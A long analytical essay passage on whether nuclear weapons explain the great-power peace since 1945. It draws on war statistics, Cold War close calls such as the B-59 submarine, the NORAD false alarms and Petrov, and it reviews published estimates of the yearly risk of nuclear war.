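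In *After the Hemoclysm*, Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel think the problem is the Correlates of War list. For the nineteenth century, it includes a war between states only if Britain or France recognised both sides as states. It therefore has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913 and omits the Opium Wars in China, which makes the past look more peaceful than it was. They prefer Project Mars, a newer list of 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011. Up to 1950, about 1.34 of these wars began each year. At that rate, about 82 would have begun in the next 61 years, but only 49 did. If the rate had not changed, the chance of so few would be below one in 10,000.

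This is good evidence that conventional wars became rarer, but the evidence is much weaker for the biggest wars. Project Mars lists ten wars with more than 100,000 soldiers killed in action from 1800 to 1950 and four from 1951 to 2011, or about one every 15 years in both periods. Spagat and colleagues point out that larger wars are so few that their test would often miss a real decline. Russia's war in Ukraine, which began after their data end, is another large war.

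The political scientist Bear Braumoeller argued in *Only the Dead* (2019) that a simple count of wars is the wrong measure. There are many more states than there used to be, but most of them could not fight each other. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen summarises Braumoeller's alternative as, roughly, how often states that could fight one another have done so. The number of pairs of states grows with the square of the number of states, and Clauset warns that dividing the number of wars by the number of all pairs would create a trend towards peace even if nothing had changed. Braumoeller counts only relevant pairs, which is meant to avoid this. He agrees with Clauset about the size of wars. According to Spagat and colleagues, Braumoeller fitted one power law to the wars before 1945 and another to those after, and could not reject the hypothesis that the two had the same slope.

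None of these studies tests great-power war on its own, which would be hard with so few cases. The peace is real, but the argument that it is unusual depends largely on how often one thinks great powers would otherwise have fought.

### Whether nuclear-armed pairs fight less

Comparing pairs of states tests the bomb's effect more directly. Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, treated each pair of states in each year as one observation, and compared pairs in which both, one or neither had nuclear weapons. War and lesser military disputes were more likely when only one state had the bomb. When both had it, the odds of war were much lower, but smaller clashes were still common enough that Rauchhaus saw support for the stability-instability paradox.

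Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, note that the earlier work estimated pairs of nuclear-armed states to be 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. Using methods they consider more suitable, they found no statistically significant difference. They also found nuclear pairs neither more nor less prone to low-level conflict, which counts against the stability-instability paradox.

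Rauchhaus's data have 805 yearly observations of nuclear pairs, with no wars, and about 455,000 other observations, with 62 wars. So large a number could arise because an ordinary regression has no finite best estimate when one group has no wars. A lower estimated risk always fits the data slightly better. If nuclear pairs had gone to war at the same rate as the others, the expected number of wars among them would have been 805 × 62/454,814, or about 0.11. The most likely result was therefore no wars, even if nuclear weapons had no deterrent effect.

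That calculation is biased against deterrence, however, because most pairs of states resemble Bolivia and Nepal, which have neither a reason nor the means to fight each other, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union had both. If nuclear pairs would otherwise have fought in one year out of a hundred, 805 observations should contain about eight wars, and zero would be remarkable. But some nuclear pairs, such as Britain and France, are close allies and add almost no information. "Not significantly less likely" therefore means only that these data cannot settle whether the bomb has an effect.

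With so little data, the decision whether to call a single clash a war can reverse the comparison:

- **Kargil, 1999.** The death toll in the fighting between India and Pakistan was close to the usual threshold of 1,000, and Pakistan's losses are disputed. If this one conflict counts as a war in Rauchhaus's data, the raw rate for nuclear pairs goes from zero to about nine times the rate for all the others.
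- **The Sino-Soviet border, 1969.** Soviet and Chinese troops fought over an island in the Ussuri River, five years after China's first nuclear test. Most estimates of the dead are well below 1,000, so the clashes usually fail to qualify. Someone who cares about whether nuclear powers will shoot at each other may think that the threshold misses the point.
- **Korea, 1950.** The Soviet Union had tested a bomb in 1949, and its pilots secretly fought American ones over Korea. Counting the Soviet Union as a party to the war would put a war between nuclear states at the very start of the record. Chinese and American armies also fought each other there for nearly three years, so anyone who regards the China of 1950 as a great power has to start the long peace in 1953.

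Researchers who count Kargil can still disagree about what it shows. The readings already described hold that the bomb either emboldened Pakistan or kept the incursion small. War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Weapons Did Not Embolden Pakistan* argues instead that the new arsenals drove neither side's decisions. On that view, Kargil shows that nuclear states can fight for ordinary reasons. India and Pakistan have had further crises since, most recently the fighting of 2025, but *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* observes that none has become a full-scale war.

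### Non-nuclear states that fight nuclear ones

Nuclear weapons have not reliably kept states without them from fighting states that have them. In *Tempting Fate*, Avey counts sixteen wars between a nuclear and a non-nuclear state from 1945 to 2010, and nineteen in which neither side had the bomb. But a world of 150 states, seven of them nuclear, has only 1,001 pairs with one nuclear state, compared with 10,153 pairs with none. With those figures, a mixed pair would be about eight or nine times as likely to have fought as a non-nuclear pair.

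The bomb need not be responsible for this, because nuclear states tend to be powerful and to have interests in many regions. Bell and Miller analysed pairs in which only one state had nuclear weapons, and found more low-level conflict but not more war. They think states expand their interests after acquiring nuclear weapons, and so have more to quarrel about. But *Does the bomb really embolden?* reanalyses their data with different assumptions about how pairs of states differ, and finds a robust deterrent effect but no robust emboldening effect.

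Avey thinks that the weaker side usually takes the bomb into account. Using it has drawbacks even against an enemy that cannot retaliate in kind. A nuclear strike might destroy what the two sides are fighting over, harm friends or neutral states, bring in new enemies or encourage others to build bombs. A non-nuclear state can therefore gamble that its opponent will hold back as long as the war does not threaten that opponent's survival. This gives militarily weak states more room to fight than strong ones, because they pose less of a threat.

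China's attack on American troops in Korea is a difficult case for Avey's theory because China was strong enough to drive them back down the peninsula, though the ground fighting stayed in Korea. Still, the general picture agrees with *Nuclear weapons as shields* (Beardsley and Asal, 2009), which studied international crises from 1945 to 2000. It found that opponents of nuclear states were more restrained about turning to violence, but that nuclear weapons had little effect on how often crises happened. This suggests that they do more to limit conflicts than to prevent them.

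### Whether the peace needed the bomb

The political scientist John Mueller argues in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons*, a 1988 article, that the great powers did not need nuclear weapons to stay at peace, because the Second World War had already made another world war look appalling. One objection is that the First World War did not prevent a second. Mueller answers that the only states able to start a third were the two big winners of the second, and both were fairly content with what they had. Soviet ideology also favoured revolution and subversion over a direct attack on the West.

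Mueller adds that the Soviet Union would have feared American industry even if the bomb had not existed. During the Second World War the United States sent it 409,526 trucks, 16 million pairs of boots and over half a pound of food per soldier per day, while itself fighting Germany and Japan. Even if Soviet troops had overrun Western Europe, they could not have stopped the Americans from mobilising behind two oceans and wearing them down.

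Mueller's own examples suggest a reply. He says leaders started both world wars because they thought they could avoid a long war of attrition. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 despite American industrial strength, hoping that early victories would break American morale. Fear of a long conventional war therefore does not deter a leader who is willing to gamble on a short one. It is much harder to hope to defeat a nuclear-armed enemy with few losses. This doesn't show that there would have been a third world war without the bomb, and Mueller may be right that neither superpower wanted one. But nuclear weapons at least made the peace depend less on leaders' good sense about conventional war.

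Other explanations have similar gaps. The spread of democracy may help explain why France and Germany no longer fight, but it cannot explain peace between the United States and a Soviet dictatorship. Trade between the superpowers was too small to do much either. In general, the statistical support for trade as a cause of peace is mixed: Cunen told Apollon that her team expects more trade to mean less risk of war, while *Can trade and security alliance help reduce interstate war?* reran an earlier study of military disputes, counting only full wars, and found no effect. (Wars are so rare that a modest effect could easily go undetected.)

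The fixed-borders explanation fits the Cold War better. Spagat and colleagues describe how North Korea tried to take the South and the United Nations force then tried to take the North, both disastrously. Afterwards Washington, Moscow and Beijing broadly accepted the existing borders and competed at the margins. But the bomb may be part of why they accepted those borders, so the effects of fixed borders and deterrence are hard to separate.

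If Mueller is right, the long peace still shows that great powers can avoid war without a world state. But it would be a much weaker example of states restraining a catastrophic weapon, since they would have avoided war for reasons that had little to do with the weapon.

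## Crises and close calls in the archives

War statistics cover only the wars that broke out, so historians have to rely on archives and interviews to learn how close the world came to nuclear war and why it didn't happen. This evidence concerns close calls, episodes in which accident, error or escalation raised the chance of nuclear use. Close calls support the claim that restraint kept the peace if fear of war or well-designed safeguards ended them, and count against it if luck did.

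Much of the evidence about nuclear crises came out late. According to the Cold War International History Project (2024), the psychologist Jim Blight was still looking for new documents on the Cuban missile crisis in 1986. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary during the crisis, had challenged the idea that anyone can manage such a crisis. Political scientists had been building models of the crisis without much hard evidence.

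### Cuba, October 1962

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building nuclear missile sites in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy imposed a naval blockade and prepared to invade. He and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, ended the crisis with a bargain. The Soviet Union would remove its missiles from Cuba, and the United States would promise not to invade and would secretly remove its own missiles from Turkey.

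Kennedy put the chance of war at "between one in three and even", although Stigler, in *The Danger of False Peril* (2016), questions whether the threat was that serious. Kennedy's fear affected how he responded on 27 October, the worst day of the crisis. When a Soviet crew shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot, he held off retaliating. In London, the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, kept Britain's nuclear bombers from dispersing to other airfields, a move that might have alarmed Moscow. Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014) describe this episode in *Too Close for Comfort*, a report for the London research institute Chatham House.

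But leaders could not control events they knew nothing about. Four Soviet submarines had sailed for Cuba. Each carried one nuclear torpedo according to the National Security Archive (2022), a research institute in Washington, or three according to Lewis and colleagues. On 27 October American ships tracked one of the submarines, B-59, and dropped practice depth charges, small explosives meant to signal it to surface. Washington had told Moscow about the signal, but nobody had told the submarine captains.

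There are two accounts of what happened next. One, in *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (Mozgovoi, 2002), comes from Vadim Orlov, who headed the submarine's radio intercept team. Orlov recalled that, with explosions going off around the submarine and no contact with Moscow, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, shouted that they would blast the Americans and die. Savitsky then calmed down, consulted a political officer and Vasili Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, and decided to surface.

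The National Security Archive pieces together the other version from the accounts of Arkhipov and Ryurik Ketov, the captain of another submarine. In this version, the danger came after B-59 had surfaced. American planes flew 20 to 30 metres overhead with searchlights on and cannons firing. Savitsky, blinded and convinced that the war had started, ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. A signals officer and his equipment blocked his way down the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the conning tower, saw that the Americans were only signalling and called Savitsky back. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

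This is poor evidence by a historian's standards. Savitsky died without leaving a public account, and Ketov was not there. In his only known public talk on the subject, translated as *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, Arkhipov presented the emergency dive as something a captain might have done and left out his own part. The submarine commanders' report to Moscow does not mention the incident, but the commanders had good reason to hide it. American deck logs confirm the chase but cannot show what happened aboard the submarine, and Russia has not declassified its files on the mission.

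Still, several officers recalled that Savitsky called for the torpedo. Lewis and colleagues write that three senior officers on B-59 had to agree before a launch, so in Orlov's version a designed safeguard may have helped. In the other version, avoiding a launch depended a good deal on a blocked stairway and on Arkhipov's being on that submarine instead of one of the other three. Savitsky thought the war had already begun, so fear of starting a nuclear war could hardly have restrained him.

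The same day, a U-2 pilot named Charles Maultsby got lost near the North Pole because the northern lights interfered with steering by the stars. He strayed into Soviet airspace, and Soviet fighters chased him for 300 miles until they ran short of fuel. Two American fighters took off from Alaska to escort him home. Because of the crisis, they carried nuclear-tipped missiles, and only the pilots' own discipline kept them from firing. McNamara heard about the lost plane more than an hour and a half after it had crossed the border. Maultsby ran out of fuel and glided clear. In a surviving letter of complaint to Kennedy, Khrushchev asked whether the Americans realised that such a plane could easily be taken for a nuclear bomber. He showed restraint by complaining instead of retaliating, but it seems to have been mostly luck that the two groups of fighters never met.

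The Americans also did not know that Soviet troops in Cuba had about a hundred short-range nuclear weapons to use against an invasion. McNamara learned of them only in 1992, at a conference in Havana, where a Soviet general said that the local commander had been free to use some of them without asking Moscow. Documents that emerged afterwards showed that Moscow had drafted an order giving him this authority but never signed it, and had forbidden any use without its approval. In recollections that the Archive posted for its series *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60*, the officer who commanded the nuclear forces in Cuba wrote that "only madmen" could start a war with such weapons. The danger was therefore smaller than McNamara feared in 1992, but troops under bombardment might not have waited for permission. Kennedy's caution prevented the invasion, but these weapons cannot have contributed to his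 caution, since he did not know about them.

### The false alarms of 1979 and 1983

On 9 November 1979 the screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence command, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. A test simulation had got into the live warning system. The best record is *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), a set of White House memos that includes Defence Secretary Harold Brown's report to President Jimmy Carter.

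Brown explained how officers found the mistake. In less than a minute, staff at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of the bomber and missile forces noticed that the warning satellites had detected no launches and the radars had detected none of the about 200 submarine missiles on NORAD's display, although both systems were working. Officers held an emergency conference one level below the one that would have brought in the president, and they dismissed the alarm within six minutes of its start. By then, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, but the president was not aboard.

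In this case, the design of the warning system did the most to avert disaster. The satellites and radars gave separate evidence, and the people assigned to compare it did so. Brown concluded that the system was fundamentally sound. He had an interest in saying so because it was his department's system, but the details support his conclusion for that morning.

He was less justified in telling Carter that new rules on connecting the test computer had made another such incident impossible. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) describes three more false alarms the following May and June, which the Pentagon blamed on a 46-cent chip. NORAD routinely sent out messages listing "000" incoming missiles, and the fault turned some of the zeros into twos. Bomber crews started their engines, but NORAD had learned something from November and launched no fighters this time. Marshal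 Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

An earlier alarm supports Shulman. On 3 October 1979 a radar on the West Coast reported with high confidence that a submarine had launched a missile that would land in the sea off Oregon. William Odom, a White House military aide, wrote in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) that the duty officer should technically have called a conference including Brown, but had only considered doing so.

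Accounts of even these well-documented episodes conflict. In a famous story, Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 2,200 incoming missiles, then called off the alarm a minute before Brzezinski planned to telephone Carter. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, while Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates it to June 1980. June seems more likely, because the November alarm came in the morning, during office hours. Kimball also writes that American bombers and missiles went on full alert in November, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert level. Brown said the alarm lasted less than six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight.

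On the night of 25 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet satellite warning centre when its computers reported five American missiles. His instructions were to pass the warning up immediately, since his superiors would have only eight to ten minutes to retaliate. Petrov thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and the system could not pick out their trails. He reported a false alarm, then waited at least a quarter of an hour to find out whether he was right. He later suggested that the satellite had mistaken reflected sunlight for launches.

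The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) credits one officer, Petrov, with stopping a Soviet nuclear launch. Lewis and colleagues are more careful, and note that someone above him might also have concluded that the alarm was false. They cite a former Soviet general, Valery Yarynich, who said that false alarms were frequent. If so, Petrov's superiors also had reason to distrust the system. But they would have had only minutes to decide, at a time when many of them feared an American attack. Most of what is known about the episode comes from interviews Petrov gave about twenty years later. The most important question is how the General Staff would have responded to the warning, and nobody outside Russia can look up the answer.

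### Able Archer 83

Six weeks after Petrov's alarm, NATO held an exercise called Able Archer 83, in which commanders rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Soviet intelligence had been watching for signs of a surprise attack since at least 1981. In a speech published by the National Security Archive (2018), Yuri Andropov, as head of the KGB, had told its officers that their main objective was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike. Soviet planners thought that an exercise would be good cover for an attack. As Lewis and colleagues describe, Able Archer 83 included several of the warning signs on the Soviet list, such as a move to wartime headquarters and new procedures for releasing weapons.

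*Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets*, by Jones and Hoffman, describes intelligence records showing that Soviet forces responded by putting fighter-bombers in East Germany on 24-hour alert with nuclear bombs loaded. An American review, released in 2015 after the Archive fought for it for twelve years, concluded that the United States may unintentionally have put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger".

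Two American decisions made the exercise less dangerous. Robert McFarlane, President Ronald Reagan's national security adviser, worried about how Moscow would see such a realistic drill, and as a precaution planners kept Reagan out of it, though historians disagree about whether he was ever meant to take part. The other decision was partly luck. Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence chief in Europe, noticed unusual Soviet activity and advised against raising the American alert level to match. The review judged that he had acted correctly but on instinct, because nobody had told him how frightened the Soviets might be.

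Historians still disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were. The National Security Archive finds that senior figures in Soviet intelligence, the armed forces and the Politburo feared a first strike "to varying degrees". The historian Simon Miles has argued that there was no real war scare around the exercise. The loaded aircraft are good evidence that Soviet commanders took precautions, but much weaker evidence that anyone in Moscow was close to ordering a strike, and no published document shows that anyone was.

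### India and Pakistan in 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and on 7 May India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir. Four days of air combat, drone attacks and missile strikes followed. On 10 May Indian missiles hit several Pakistani air bases, including one near the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. Pakistan's military said the prime minister had called a meeting of the authority in charge of nuclear weapons. The defence minister then denied that it had met. A ceasefire began that afternoon.

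Both governments knowingly ran the kind of risk Schelling described, and no computer had failed. The news of the meeting may have been meant to make that risk visible. Both governments also left themselves a way out. India said its first strikes had avoided military targets, and by 10 May each side could tell its public it had won. American officials claimed credit for the ceasefire, while India insisted the two armies had arranged it directly.

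Leaders' fear of a wider war probably did most to stop the fighting between India and Pakistan, but the evidence is largely statements by governments that stood to gain from them. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that the military had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether one incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. He may have been exaggerating to show how reckless India had been. If he was right, the leaders' caution mattered less at that moment than how a few officers read a radar screen.

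### Why organisations have accidents

Scott Sagan's debate with Waltz centred on how armed forces handle their weapons. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan examined that question using American military records and compared two theories of dangerous technology. High-reliability theorists had studied organisations with surprisingly few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They hold that an organisation can make almost any technology safe if its leaders put safety first, install backup systems, train junior staff to act well on their own and learn from mistakes.

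The rival theory, the sociologist Charles Perrow's normal accident theory, holds that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complex here means that parts affect each other in ways the designers did not foresee, and tightly coupled means that a failure spreads before anyone can step in. Sagan added organisational politics to the theory. Commanders want their forces to be safe, but they also want them ready and their own records clean, so they may hide mistakes instead of learning from them.

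Sagan found a long series of near-accidents involving nuclear weapons, which had looked like an easy case for the high-reliability theorists because no accident had ever set one off. During the Cuban crisis, a guard at an airfield in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off sabotage alarms across the region. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to their nuclear-armed fighters believing that war had begun. An officer stopped them on the runway by flashing his car's lights.

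Sagan also showed that backups can cause accidents. The air force kept a bomber flying near its warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, so that if the radar went silent the crew could report whether the Soviets had destroyed it. In 1968 one of these bombers, carrying four hydrogen bombs, caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base. If it had hit the radar station, the crash could have caused the kind of false warning the flights were meant to prevent.

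This evidence shows convincingly that military organisations are less reliable than they claim. It is weaker support for Perrow's view that disaster is inevitable. Perrow, like Einstein when he forecast war, gave no date for his prediction. The near-accidents also all stopped short of disaster, and a high-reliability theorist can ask why.

### Luck or prudence

Lewis and colleagues list thirteen cases of near nuclear use from 1962 to 2002. They conclude that the world has been lucky, and that individuals, often disobeying their instructions, have "saved the day" several times. The list includes the false alarms and Able Archer, but also a 1973 meeting at which Israel's defence minister, Moshe Dayan, asked to prepare a nuclear demonstration and the prime minister, Golda Meir, refused. Meir's refusal was an act of restraint by a leader, so it is odd to count it as evidence of luck.

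In *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck* (2017), Benoît Pelopidas argues that luck tends to disappear from the lessons people draw from nuclear crises. Participants and historians often admit that luck mattered in the Cuban missile crisis. Yet officials and strategists treat the outcome as proof that skilled leaders can manage a nuclear crisis, and they recommend whatever Kennedy did. If the same decisions could easily have ended in war, they are a poor guide for the next president. Pelopidas is surely right about this. But anyone who claims that luck decided a case still has to explain what might have gone differently and why nothing else would have prevented war.

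Tertrais, in *“On the brink”—really?* (2017), reviewed 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In his view, the people in charge of nuclear weapons have, with rare exceptions, been careful and responsible, and none of the episodes came very close to nuclear use.

For a false alarm to cause a launch, somebody has to believe it, other sensors have to fail to contradict it, and a leader has to decide within minutes to kill millions of people, perhaps when there is no crisis. No American or Soviet leader is known to have come near ordering a launch because of a false alarm. Petrov doubted his alarm because a five-missile attack made no sense, and most officers with his training could have seen that. Luck is a strained explanation for why people in different countries, under different systems, kept making the cautious choice. It is more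 likely that they all understood what a nuclear war would mean, as deterrence theory would predict.

This fits the 1979 alarm very well but B-59 badly. Savitsky was an experienced officer who, by most accounts, called for a nuclear torpedo because he had misread the situation. A long run of cautious choices shows only that reckless ones are uncommon. Even if he was a rare exception, one might have been enough to start a nuclear war.

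### A failing system or one that held

The same close call can usually support both optimism and pessimism about nuclear restraint. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. Arms Control Wonk (2019) points out that deterrence, diplomacy and arms control cannot explain why such accidents did not end in an explosion. A government engineer, Parker Jones, later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of the bombs from detonating. An optimist can answer that the switch worked as intended, while a pessimist will point to all the other safety devices that failed.

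Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, doubts that anybody knows why there has been no thermonuclear war. Historians have read millions of pages on the First World War without agreeing on what caused it, and explaining a war that did not happen is harder still, though some kinds of evidence would help.

A full count of errors, including routine ones, would help show how well the safeguards worked. Suppose a warning system has three independent checks, each of which catches nine errors in ten. Out of 1,000 errors, the first check would stop 900, the second 90 and the third 9, and one would get through. A few alarming episodes that reached the last check would then be normal, as long as about ten times as many had stopped at the check before. If the records showed nearly as many errors caught late as early, the checks would be failing together, and the system would be much weaker than one with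 independent checks.

No complete count exists of any nuclear state's close calls. *The chance of accidental nuclear war has been going down* reports that Sagan thought the cases he had found were "just the tip of the iceberg" because they were so hard to dig out, and adds that other countries are less open than the United States. The gaps could make the danger look smaller or larger than it was. Secrecy hides serious incidents, but historians also leave out the hundreds of small errors that somebody caught at once, which are the best evidence that the checks work.

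It would also help to know what would have happened if the person who stopped the error had followed the rules. We can almost check this in one case. Late in 1962 the Soviets arrested the Western spy Oleg Penkovsky and used his emergency signal, which was supposed to mean that a Soviet attack was imminent. The call reached a British officer and an American officer in Moscow. According to Lewis and colleagues, the British officer guessed that Penkovsky had been caught and, against his instructions, told nobody. The American passed the warning on as he was supposed to. His superiors made further checks, and the worst result was that the Soviets caught and expelled an American diplomat. The British officer's disobedience therefore probably saved nobody, because the next check worked. Soviet records might show the same about Petrov, or that he was the last obstacle.

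It is hardest to judge how the checks perform when an error coincides with a crisis. The alarms of 1979 and 1980 came when nobody in Washington expected an attack. According to the National Security Archive's summary, Sagan argues that officials might have been jumpier if relations with Moscow had been worse or the Soviets had been testing missiles at the time. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan, which protested but did not retaliate. Had the same accident happened in May 2025, when Indian missiles were already hitting Pakistani air bases, Pakistan would have had no reason to think it was a mistake.

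## Estimates of the yearly risk of nuclear war

Archives can show that a test tape or a lost plane made nuclear war more likely, but not how much more likely. The simplest way to estimate the yearly risk is to work out which values are consistent with nobody having used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

### What 81 clear years can rule out

If the risk of a nuclear attack is r in every year, the chance of 81 years without one is (1 − r)⁸¹. That chance is 44 per cent if the yearly risk is 1 per cent, and 19 per cent if it is 2 per cent. It falls to 5 per cent, the usual cut-off for statistical significance, at a yearly risk of about 3.6 per cent. The record is therefore good evidence against a yearly risk of 5 per cent, which would have left only a 1.6 per cent chance of avoiding an attack for this long. But it is consistent with both a very low risk and a risk of about 1 per cent a year,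 at which an attack by now would have been slightly more likely than not.

The estimate becomes more precise only slowly as more years pass. It would take about 300 years without a nuclear war to exclude a risk of 1 per cent a year, and about 3,000 to exclude 0.1 per cent.

The risk has certainly not been constant. The arithmetic still works for the average, because the record limits only the total risk the world has run, and a single crisis can make up a large part of that total. If the chance of nuclear war in the missile crisis was one in three, Kennedy's lower figure, that fortnight added as much risk as 0.5 per cent a year for 81 years. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the odds at one in 100, according to the Stanford engineer Martin Hellman in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*. On Bundy's figure, the crisis added the equivalent of only about 0.01 per cent a year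 over the same period. The two men attended the same meetings, but their figures imply added risks that differ by a factor of about 40.

### A model of false alarms

Analysts can also break the path to nuclear war into steps and estimate the probability of each. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses a fault tree to do this for a war in which the United States or Russia launches missiles because it mistakes a false alarm for an attack. A fault tree is a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to a disaster. Analysts multiply the probabilities of failures that must all occur, and add the rates of routes that would each be enough to cause the disaster.

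In the American procedure, a warning from one kind of sensor leads officers to hold a first conference. If a second kind of sensor confirms the warning, they hold a more serious one, and if they are still confident, they call the president. From 1977 to 1983 there were between 43 and 255 conferences of the first kind each year, and either none or two of the second. Barrett and colleagues assumed that the Soviet and Russian systems work in much the same way. They put the yearly chance of a crisis like Cuba somewhere between 0 and 6 per cent, most likely 2 per cent, and assumed that it would last 13 to 30 days. During a crisis, a warning from a single sensor might reach the leaders if nobody explained it in time. (They also included terrorist explosions that look like the start of an attack, but these added little.)

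The chance that a leader would launch in response to a false alarm is the hardest number to estimate. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one false alarm that had led a leader to consider launching, in 1995, when Russian warning systems picked up a Norwegian scientific rocket that looked like an American submarine missile. For failures that have never happened, they started by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updated on the known cases. After one case without a launch, this rule still gives an average probability of one in three. That figure mostly reflects the lack of evidence about how leaders behave, and the researchers concede that the weakness of their method may be most obvious here. Under the same rule, halving the number of past false alarms does not halve the estimated risk, because fewer alarms also mean less evidence that officers dismiss them.

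Their preprint gives a mean risk of 2 per cent a year and a median of 0.9 per cent, with a 90 per cent range from 0.02 to 7 per cent. If leaders would never believe an alarm in calm times, the mean falls to 1 per cent and the median to 0.3 per cent. The way officers handled the alarms of 1979 and 1980 supports this assumption, though it cannot show that leaders would always be so sceptical.

Barrett and colleagues checked their model against the 37 years without a nuclear war from 1975, roughly when the warning procedures took their current form, to 2012. That record rules out only a yearly risk above about 8 per cent. By 2026 there have been 51 such years. If the yearly risk were 7 per cent, the chance of going that long without a nuclear war would be about 2.5 per cent, so the record now rules out the top of the model's range but is consistent with most of it.

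The researchers think that some of their inputs are too high, but that the total may still be too low because nobody can list every way the system might fail. The model also leaves out deliberate attacks and every other pair of nuclear states. It is probably more useful for comparing precautions than for estimating the total risk. For example, if both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have longer to judge a warning, and the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent a year, though each side would need a way to check where the other's submarines were. If the model is even roughly right, the two governments have run a good deal of risk they could have removed.

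### Hellman's one per cent

In 2008 Hellman estimated the yearly risk of a full-scale nuclear war from just one cause, another crisis over Cuba, at 0.02 to 0.5 per cent. The course handout *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2012) explains the steps. Three events in fifty years could have set off such a crisis, a rate of 6 per cent a year. One of the three did, which gives a rate of 2 per cent a year for crises. Together these steps divide one crisis by fifty years, and Hellman later merged them.

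Hellman then gave such a crisis a 10 to 50 per cent chance of leading to the use of a nuclear weapon. His final range implies the same 10 to 50 per cent chance that the first use would grow into full-scale war. He set aside Bundy's estimate of 1 per cent partly because Bundy had not known about the Soviet nuclear torpedoes or the battlefield weapons in Cuba. This is a good reason to think Bundy's figure was too low, but it does not show by how much. Using Bundy's 1 per cent instead of 10 per cent for the chance of first use would have lowered the bottom of the final range to 0.002 per cent.

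Hellman's later estimate covers all causes and is about 1 per cent a year, by which he means anything from 0.3 to 3 per cent. He reaches it by ruling out figures ten times higher and ten times lower. In *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, Hellman (2020) points out that 10 per cent is too high because it would have left less than one chance in 500 of surviving sixty years. He thinks 0.1 per cent is too low because it would mean that present policies could continue for about 1,000 years. At the past rate, that period would contain about fifteen crises as serious as the Cuban missile crisis, and he expects that at least one of them would end in nuclear war.

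The lower bound is poorly supported. A risk of 0.1 per cent a year implies a 63 per cent chance of war within 1,000 years, so it is consistent with war being likely over fifteen crises. With one such crisis every 66 years, a risk of 1 per cent a year requires each to have about a two-thirds chance of ending in nuclear war, unless other causes add to the risk. Hellman also reports that most of the roughly 1,000 people he has asked informally agree with both bounds, but this shows only that many people share his intuition.

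Hellman's better argument for looking beyond the number of years without a nuclear war is a comparison with the supersonic airliner Concorde. No passenger had died in a Concorde crash before July 2000, so by that measure it was the safest plane in the world. But its tyres failed at least ten times as often as those of ordinary airliners, and more than one in ten of its tyre failures punctured a fuel tank. In the crash that July, a tyre burst, the fuel tank ruptured and the fuel caught fire. Hellman argues that anyone who had studied the earlier tyre failures could have seen the danger, and that nuclear close calls give the same kind of warning.

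The comparison is weakest at the last steps. Engineers could have used other aircraft to estimate how often leaking fuel catches fire, but there is no other set of nuclear crises to draw on. Hellman suggests using war games and failures of deterrence before the nuclear age instead. He thinks it would not be unreasonable to put the chance that the submarine B-59 would fire its torpedo at about 25 per cent, since one of the two officers involved wanted to fire it. The behaviour of two officers is weak evidence for such an estimate, especially since accounts of what they did conflict.

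Hellman's *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2022) compared the risk before Russia invaded Ukraine to playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years, and the risk during the war to playing every year. With a six-chamber revolver, that is a rise from about 1 per cent a year to 17 per cent. The forecasters in Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 at 0.35 per cent, almost fifty times lower. The absence of nuclear war since then does not show which estimate is right, because even at 17 per cent a year the world had a 58 per cent chance of getting through the first three years of the war without one.

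### What experts and forecasters expect

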